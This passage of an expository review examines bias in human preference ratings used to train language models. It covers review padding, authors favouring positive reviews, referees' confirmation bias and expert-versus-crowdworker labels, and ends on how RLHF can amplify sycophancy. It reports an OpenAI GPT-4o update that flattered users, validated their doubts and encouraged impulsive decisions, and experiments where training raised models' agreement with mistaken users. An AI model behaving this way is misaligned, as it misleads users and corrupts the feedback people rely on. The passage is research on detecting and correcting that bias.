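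This seems to conflict with the evidence from SciArena, where Hou and colleagues found no preference for longer answers after adjusting statistically for content. Goldberg and colleagues instead controlled the text directly. SciArena's voters also saw two answers side by side, while the NeurIPS judges saw only one version of a review. Repetition is easier to notice next to a shorter text that makes the same points. Showing both versions of a review to the same judge would help to test whether this explains the different results.

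The judges were volunteers whose scores had no consequences, so they may have read less carefully than they would have for a real decision. The same is true of many people who label data. There were no lay judges, so the trial can't show whether researchers resist padding better than other people. But specialists gave higher marks to text they should have found tedious, even with the relevant paper in front of them.

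### Authors judging reviews of their own papers

Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors to rate the reviews of their own submissions. Authors gave higher ratings to reviews that recommended acceptance, but those reviews may have been better. To test for bias, the researchers compared pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection, that the same author had rated for the same paper. They kept only pairs in which the longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter. At least two people other than the authors also had to have rated each review, and their average scores for the two reviews had to be within one point of each other.

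This left 418 pairs. On average, authors rated the accepting review 1.41 points higher on the seven-point scale, and they preferred it in 82% of pairs, again counting ties as half. The ratings affected neither the reviewers nor the decision on the paper, so authors had nothing to gain from them.

The matching was rough because outsiders' ratings are unreliable. When two evaluators rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random scores. Two reviews with similar ratings could therefore differ in quality, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Goldberg and colleagues' model of the scores implies that review quality has a standard deviation of about 0.76 points, so the accepting reviews would have to be nearly two standard deviations better on average. Reviewers, meta-reviewers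 and outside experts showed no strong tendency to rate favourable reviews higher.

Authors know their papers best, so they may notice that a hostile reviewer has misread a proof when outsiders don't. That could explain some of the 1.12-point gap in their scores for understanding. But reviewers can also like a paper because they have misread it, and authors apparently minded those misreadings much less.

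The authors and the other evaluators came from the same research community, and the analysis compared their judgements of the same reviews, so general training in machine learning is a poor explanation for the gap between them. The clearest difference between the two groups was that the authors had written the papers being reviewed. The gap was also two and a half times as large as the effect of padding, although the two figures come from different designs and aren't strictly comparable.

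A favourable review both praises the author's work and agrees with the author that it is good, so this evidence concerns flattery as much as agreement. To isolate agreement, an experimenter has to use texts that don't discuss the reader's own work and vary only whether they support the reader's beliefs.

### Results that fit the referee's outlook

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, used nearly that design. He selected 75 guest reviewers from the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods, such as rewarding children for classroom work. Psychologists were then arguing over whether such rewards undermine a child's interest in a task once the rewards stop, and behaviourists mostly denied that they do.

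Mahoney asked the referees to review a short manuscript on this question, without telling them that the experiment it described was invented. Every referee saw the same introduction and methods. For one group, the results supported the behaviourist view. For a second group, he swapped the labels and data of the rewarded children with those of a comparison group, so that the same figures contradicted it. A third group saw no results. Two more groups saw ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted in favour of behaviourism for one group and against it for the other.

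The table gives average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, for the three groups that didn't receive a discussion. The last row gives the share of referees who noticed an error that Mahoney had accidentally left in the manuscript. The methods section said that the researchers had divided eight children into three equal groups, which is impossible, and the results table listed 12 children.

| | Results supported the referee's outlook | Results contradicted it | No results |
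|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Noticed the error | 25% | 71% | 36% |

Referees judged identical methods to be much worse when they led to an unwelcome result. Their record of catching an error in the paper is even more telling, because the error had nothing to do with anyone's theory. Three of 12 referees found it when the results were welcome, compared with ten of 14 when they weren't. These specialists had the skill to find the mistake, but they used it much more often on a paper they disagreed with. Park and colleagues similarly found that crowdworkers spotted more contradictions in reasoning that reached an unpopular verdict.

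With groups this small, the difference in how many referees noticed the error only just reaches statistical significance. Among referees who saw ambiguous results, seven of 13 noticed the error when the discussion favoured behaviourism, compared with four of 14 when it opposed behaviourism, which is the reverse of what bias would predict. The slant of the discussion also had no clear effect on these referees' ratings, and they consistently recommended rejection. Apparently, a conclusion the referees liked could not make up for weak data.

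Mahoney's design also leaves some doubt about whether the referees preferred the behaviourist result because it agreed with their own views. He inferred those views from the journal they reviewed for rather than asking them. He also had no comparison group of referees who thought rewards were harmful. If such referees had also preferred the behaviourist result, agreement with their own views couldn't explain the preference.

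A referee may also have had good reasons for doubt. If earlier evidence strongly supports one answer, a contrary result is more likely to come from a faulty experiment, so it makes sense to look harder for faults. *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecture on bias in research, argues that studies of confirmation bias are often artificial and that their criteria for calling reasoning mistaken are often poorly justified. But a referee who has good reason to be more suspicious of surprising results should still notice an impossible sample size in an expected one.

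The later literature has no prominent direct replication of Mahoney's experiment, but it does include several related studies. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises one in which Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals judge a fabricated trial that reported either a positive finding or no difference. Reviewers of the no-difference version found more errors, scored the methods lower and were less likely to recommend publication. Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes an experiment at a psychology conference that also suggests a preference for positive results. Neither experiment shows that reviewers favour what they already believe, because a reviewer with no prior opinion could also find a positive result more interesting.

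*Nudging accurate scientific communication* separates a preference for positive results from a preference for results that match one's beliefs. Participants who thought a hypothesis equally likely to be true or false still preferred experiments with positive results (a coefficient of 0.37). Each step towards believing the hypothesis, on a five-point scale, added 0.29 to the coefficient. This gives 0.95 for the firmest believers and −0.21, a slight preference for negative results, for the firmest disbelievers. The researchers found the same pattern in two studies. This supports Mahoney's interpretation, although choosing between experiments differs from checking a manuscript for errors.

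### Agreement with the rater and with someone else

The raters in the 2023 crowdworker experiment judged answers to a misconception that someone else had stated. An expert in that position can use their knowledge to reject an answer that agrees with the misconception. If a user writes that antibiotics cure colds, a physician will see that an answer endorsing this is wrong, and has no reason to defend the user's belief. The referees and authors were in a different position because the text they judged agreed or disagreed with them.

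Suppose a question contains a false belief, and one answer agrees with it while the other corrects it. Suppose also that, in the Bradley-Terry formula, a supportive tone raises an answer's score by 0.3 points for any rater, and a claim the rater believes to be false lowers it by 1 point.

| Invented rater | Lead of the agreeing answer | Votes for the agreeing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who knows the belief is false | 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 | 33% |
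| Lay rater with no opinion | 0.3 | 57% |
| Expert who holds the false belief | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 79% |

An expert who holds a false belief penalises an answer that corrects it, because the correction looks false to them. Their vote is then worse than one from someone who knows nothing about the subject. If experts also look harder for faults in answers they dislike, as Mahoney's referees seem to have done, the wrong answer's lead over the correction would be even larger.

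Experts' beliefs about settled questions are mostly true, so an answer that agrees with a cardiologist about the heart is usually right, and favouring it does little harm. Favouring agreement is riskiest where specialists are divided, where the accepted view has recently changed, or where the answer bears on the rater's own work. Adding raters won't help if they all belong to the same school of thought, as the referees from Mahoney's behaviourist journal presumably did.

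A test of whether experts resist sycophancy therefore needs to record whose belief each answer agrees with. If the false beliefs all belong to imaginary users and the experts know they are false, the experts will probably do well, but the result won't apply to platforms such as MedArena, where clinicians vote on answers to their own questions. A better test would start by recording the raters' own positions, and would include some questions on which those positions are known to be wrong.

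Developers can reduce the problem by having someone other than the asker judge the answer. The NeurIPS results suggest this could work, since evaluators who hadn't written the papers showed no strong preference for favourable reviews. For disputed questions, developers could recruit raters from each side and compare their votes. Mahoney proposed that referees judge a study's relevance and methods before they see its results. Raters could check an answer's sources before they read its conclusion, although the two are hard to separate in a short answer.

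## Training data labelled by experts

Few of the studies of professionals described so far had lay raters judge the same answers. MultiPref, a public preference dataset, did. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models, and two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant subject judged each pair. Because both groups saw the same questions and answers, any difference between them can't be due to the material. SciArena's researchers seemed less drawn to length than the public on other sites, but that could be because they were judging different material.

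### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reduced raters' judgements on a five-point scale to a win for either answer or a tie. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of pairs, leaving no expert majority. The rule for settling these splits affects any comparison with the crowdworkers. To avoid choosing a rule, Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other.

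On those pairs, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A developer who switched from crowdworkers to experts would reverse about one in eleven of these labels. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because raters tend to agree on the easier pairs. Estimates for the whole dataset run from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one counts the splits. The 2.5% comes from counting every split as a tie and dividing the same 265 or so reversals by all 10,461 pairs, so it is not separate evidence.

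The 9.2% need not be an effect of expertise, because equally skilled groups would also reverse each other sometimes. Suppose every rater picks the better answer 82% of the time and makes independent mistakes. Two groups of two that each agree internally would then name opposite winners about 9% of the time. Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, supports this explanation. Its two groups were the benchmark's own authors and recruited experts, and they reversed each other on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. The reversals show how much a label depends on who happened to give it, but not that the experts' labels are better, because neither dataset includes an independent record of which answer was right.

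Disagreement between experts isn't always caused by error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked at the 39% of MultiPref pairs on which the four raters disagreed about the winner and at least one felt strongly. They read a sample of these pairs and noted the likely causes of disagreement, sometimes several for one pair. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements, formatting in 20%, an unclear request in 20%, and errors in the answers in 14%. In one pair, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. A graduate degree wouldn't help a rater decide which answer is better. However, the count doesn't separate experts from crowdworkers, and the researchers could have missed the same errors as the raters.

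Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and found that they scored the majority's choice about as far ahead of the other answer when raters disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority's didn't solve the problem. A developer who pays for expert votes and gets an even split may therefore still train a model to favour one side.

### Why the ranking of models barely moved

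Jha got the same ranking of the six models from the experts' labels as from the crowdworkers'. Many of the reversals cancel, because a model that loses some comparisons when the raters change wins others. Changing the raters moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and most neighbouring models in the ranking were about that far apart or more. Two models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places.

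Models in a longer ranking would be closer together. Jha estimates that changing the raters would have an 86% chance of moving at least one model in a ranking of ten, and would almost certainly do so in a ranking of 20. This assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that the raters affect each one independently. Public leaderboards often list far more than six models, so a ranking based on experts' votes could differ from one based on crowdworkers' votes even if neither group is more accurate.

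Jha did not train a reward model, but suggests that reward models are more exposed than rankings because they learn from individual labels. Scattered reversals would partly cancel out in training too, but a consistent difference in the kind of answer each group rewards would remain.

### What each group rewards

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in about 10,000 of the MultiPref pairs. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge which answer in each pair had more of a given trait, then measured how closely the votes followed that trait. Their score multiplies Cohen's kappa by the share of pairs on which the comparison gives a clear result. The score is 0 when a trait has no relation to the votes and 1 when raters always choose the answer with more of the trait.

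| The preferred answer is | Experts | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured in format | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Heavier in bold and italics | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26 and −0.27 | −0.31 and −0.32 | −0.32 |

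Each human group has two figures because Findeis and colleagues divided its votes into two sets. The two sets give similar figures, so the gap on length is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is still small. Converted into votes, the figures mean that experts chose the more verbose answer at least 65% of the time and crowdworkers at least 68%. The two groups hardly differed on bold and italics.

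Even this modest difference may not show that experts resist these features. Findeis and colleagues plausibly suggest that crowdworkers follow simpler rules of thumb, but more erratic voting by the experts would also pull their figures towards zero. The experts' figures for length, conciseness and formality are all lower by about a sixth, which is roughly the pattern that adding random votes would produce. The figure for factual correctness would help to distinguish between these explanations. If experts followed length less but correctness more, erratic voting couldn't explain both differences.

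On Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues measured scores of 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confident statements. The table lists only the five traits on which the MultiPref groups differed most, so if the researchers tested the same traits on MultiPref, experts and crowdworkers differed by no more than about 0.06 on either of these two. The groups would then not differ dramatically in how they treat a confident tone, but they could still differ as much as they do on length.

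The last column helps explain another of Jha's results. Three language models that judged MultiPref pairs agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for length and formatting is also closer to the crowdworkers' than to the experts'. A developer who tests an automatic judge against crowdworkers may therefore overestimate how well it stands in for experts. Jha suggests that such judges may have acquired this tendency from training on crowdworkers' votes, but could not test this.

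### Warranted and unwarranted agreement

A preference for agreeable answers is harmful only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta tried to separate cases where the user is wrong from cases where the user is right in three public datasets. Crowdworkers labelled Anthropic's HH-RLHF by choosing the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Members of the public voted for answers on Chatbot Arena. For Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers at a time.

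A language model labelled each claim in the user's message with a category such as valid, false, contested or unsupported. It then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and flagged answers that endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Its decisions matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 answers. In all 24 of the other cases, the model flagged an answer that the majority did not.

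| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Unwarranted agreement preferred, when only one answer had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 50% |

The researchers conclude that these preferences are weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Preferred answers were only 2.3 percentage points more likely than rejected ones to contain unwarranted agreement in HH-RLHF, 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. But in 80 to 87% of pairs, either both answers contained it or neither did, which makes these differences smaller. The last column, calculated from the published shares, excludes those pairs. When only one answer in a Chatbot Arena pair contained unwarranted agreement, people chose that answer 55% of the time.

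Raters more strongly disliked the opposite fault, challenging a valid claim. When only one of two answers on Chatbot Arena did this, voters chose it about 26% of the time. They were right to avoid it, but the researchers point out that a reward model trained mainly on valid claims may learn that agreement is good in general, and then reward agreement with false ones too.

Results also varied widely around the averages. When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer won by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but lost by 2.3 points on Community Alignment. When users who made a false claim seemed open to correction, Chatbot Arena voters preferred less agreeable answers by 3.5 points.

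None of these datasets relied on domain experts, so the analysis can't show whether experts lean less towards agreement. It does show that ordinary people can produce labels with almost no such lean. Community Alignment's instructions or broader choice of raters may have helped, as the researchers suggest, but its topics also differed, with far more conversations about users' views of themselves and fewer about facts. Ties were more frequent in Community Alignment, but with ties excluded, the more agreeable answer still won only 52% of the time there, compared with 59% in the other two datasets.

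### How MultiPref could answer the question

MultiPref includes expert votes, which those three datasets lack. Findeis and colleagues' comparison emphasises style most, but the records could also be used to estimate agreement and assertiveness separately. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), MultiPref covers 227 raters and includes each rater's expertise, the strength of each preference, a separate judgement of truthfulness and the reasons given.

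An analyst could run a grader like Meta's on the MultiPref questions to find those that contain a false belief. The next step would be to score both answers for agreement with the user and for how certain they sound, and then fit the following formula to the experts' votes and the crowdworkers' votes separately:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + g × difference in agreement + h × difference in assertiveness)

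Here g and h are style coefficients. Both groups judged the same pairs, so one unit of agreement would mean the same thing for each, unlike in the comparisons between voting sites. The analyst would also need to allow for length and accuracy, since a more certain tone may be justified.

The truthfulness judgements could show why a rater chose an agreeing answer. A physician who marked it as more truthful probably shared the user's mistake. A physician who preferred it despite marking it as less truthful was responding to something else, such as its supportive tone. Shapira and colleagues proposed both explanations.

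There may be too few pairs that set an agreeing answer against a correcting one. With 300 such pairs, each group would contribute 600 votes, and the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large advantage for experts, but not one as small as their apparent advantage on length.

### The testers who felt that something was off

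OpenAI has described a case in which expert testers noticed a problem that ordinary users' votes did not reveal. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests before the release had generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

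OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers who know its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Their expertise was therefore in model behaviour, unlike that of physicians or lawyers checking answers in their own field. They also spent a long time with the model, whereas a rater usually sees only two answers at a time. A single flattering reply can look like kindness, and the problem may become obvious only after many such replies.

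The testers' warning was vague. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. This is also a single case, and we know about it because the release went wrong. It is unclear how often similar doubts turned out to be unfounded, so the episode is weak evidence about the testers' accuracy.

OpenAI's update is better evidence about users' ratings. It added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the influence of the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The trial with users then relied partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in it, however many people took part.

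### Errors in answers rated flawless

A year earlier, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out mistakes in other models' answers. The researchers ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating.

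The two percentages have different bases. The 24% counts only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, while the 6% also covers answers with nothing to report. If CriticGPT reported a problem in half of all answers, the 24% would equal 12% of the total. If it reported one in a quarter of them, the 24% would equal 6% of the total, no more than the second rater found unaided. Some of the 24% may also be false alarms, because CriticGPT sometimes invented problems and reviewers could have believed it.

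Even so, the result suggests that a second opinion is a poor test of whether the first was right. The second rater usually found nothing seriously wrong either, although some of the answers had faults that both raters would presumably have recognised once someone pointed them out. The raters came from OpenAI's usual pool of contractors. Those who reviewed code had a median of five years' experience with Python, but most of the "flawless" answers did not involve code, so the figures are little guide to how specialists judge answers in their own subject.

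OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024) notes that a model's mistakes become subtler as it improves, and that on very complex tasks even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge an answer. Raters in the study agreed with each other more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. A developer who plants known errors in the work that experts rate would also learn how many of them the experts miss, which can't be learned from how often the experts agree.

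### Why a small shared bias matters

Collecting more votes tends to cancel out raters' mistakes, unless the raters share the same ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* adds that raters can share mistakes without influencing one another, if something pushes most of them the same way.

If experts lean even slightly towards the wrong answer, collecting more votes can make their collective label look more reliable while making it more likely to be wrong. Suppose each expert has a 52.5% chance of preferring an answer that agrees with a mistaken user. A label based on one vote is wrong 52.5% of the time, but a label based on the majority of 101 votes is wrong 69% of the time, and with 1,001 votes this rises to 94%.

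Under Shapira and colleagues' condition, training can then further increase the lean towards agreement if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. Only votes between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create that difference, so even if a developer has a million careful expert labels, the result depends on the few that make this comparison.

The damage also depends on how often the model agreed with mistaken users before training. Chatbot Arena's lean towards unwarranted agreement was 55 to 45, the same as in the earlier example, where training raised a model's rate of agreement with mistaken users from 50% to 73%. The same training would raise a rate of 1% to only 2.7%. A shared bias therefore does most harm on questions where the model is about as likely to agree as to disagree. These questions may well be hard for experts too, as they were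 for the physicians in the dermatology study.

The effect of a very small lean is harder to predict, because a reward model never reproduces the votes perfectly. Shapira and colleagues calculate how large a lean must be to guarantee higher scores for agreement. If the reward model is off by one percentage point on average and no vote is more lopsided than 90 to 10, the threshold is roughly 53 to 47. Below that, the reward model's errors could hide or reverse the lean. In their experiments, a model agreed with mistaken users more often after RLHF than before it.

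The researchers at Meta found that a bias of this kind grew during training. They trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on scores from an AI judge, using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. After 10 steps of training, the copies trained to emphasise the value showed 0.3 points more unwarranted agreement than those trained to suppress it. The difference reached 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and nearly 3 after 1,000. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, whereas randomly chosen values increased unwarranted agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment therefore shows that optimisation can enlarge a consistent bias, but not how often it does. It also shows that a rubric can create a shared bias, since it gives every judge the same instruction.

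Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward instead of waiting for unbiased raters. The developer subtracts a penalty from the reward for any answer that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the 55-to-45 example, the penalty is 0.2 points, the difference in score between agreeing and correcting answers. This leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before training. The method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which can be implicit, and someone has to decide which of the users' beliefs are false. Knowledge of the subject helps with that decision, and an expert can make it before seeing any answer that might flatter or persuade.
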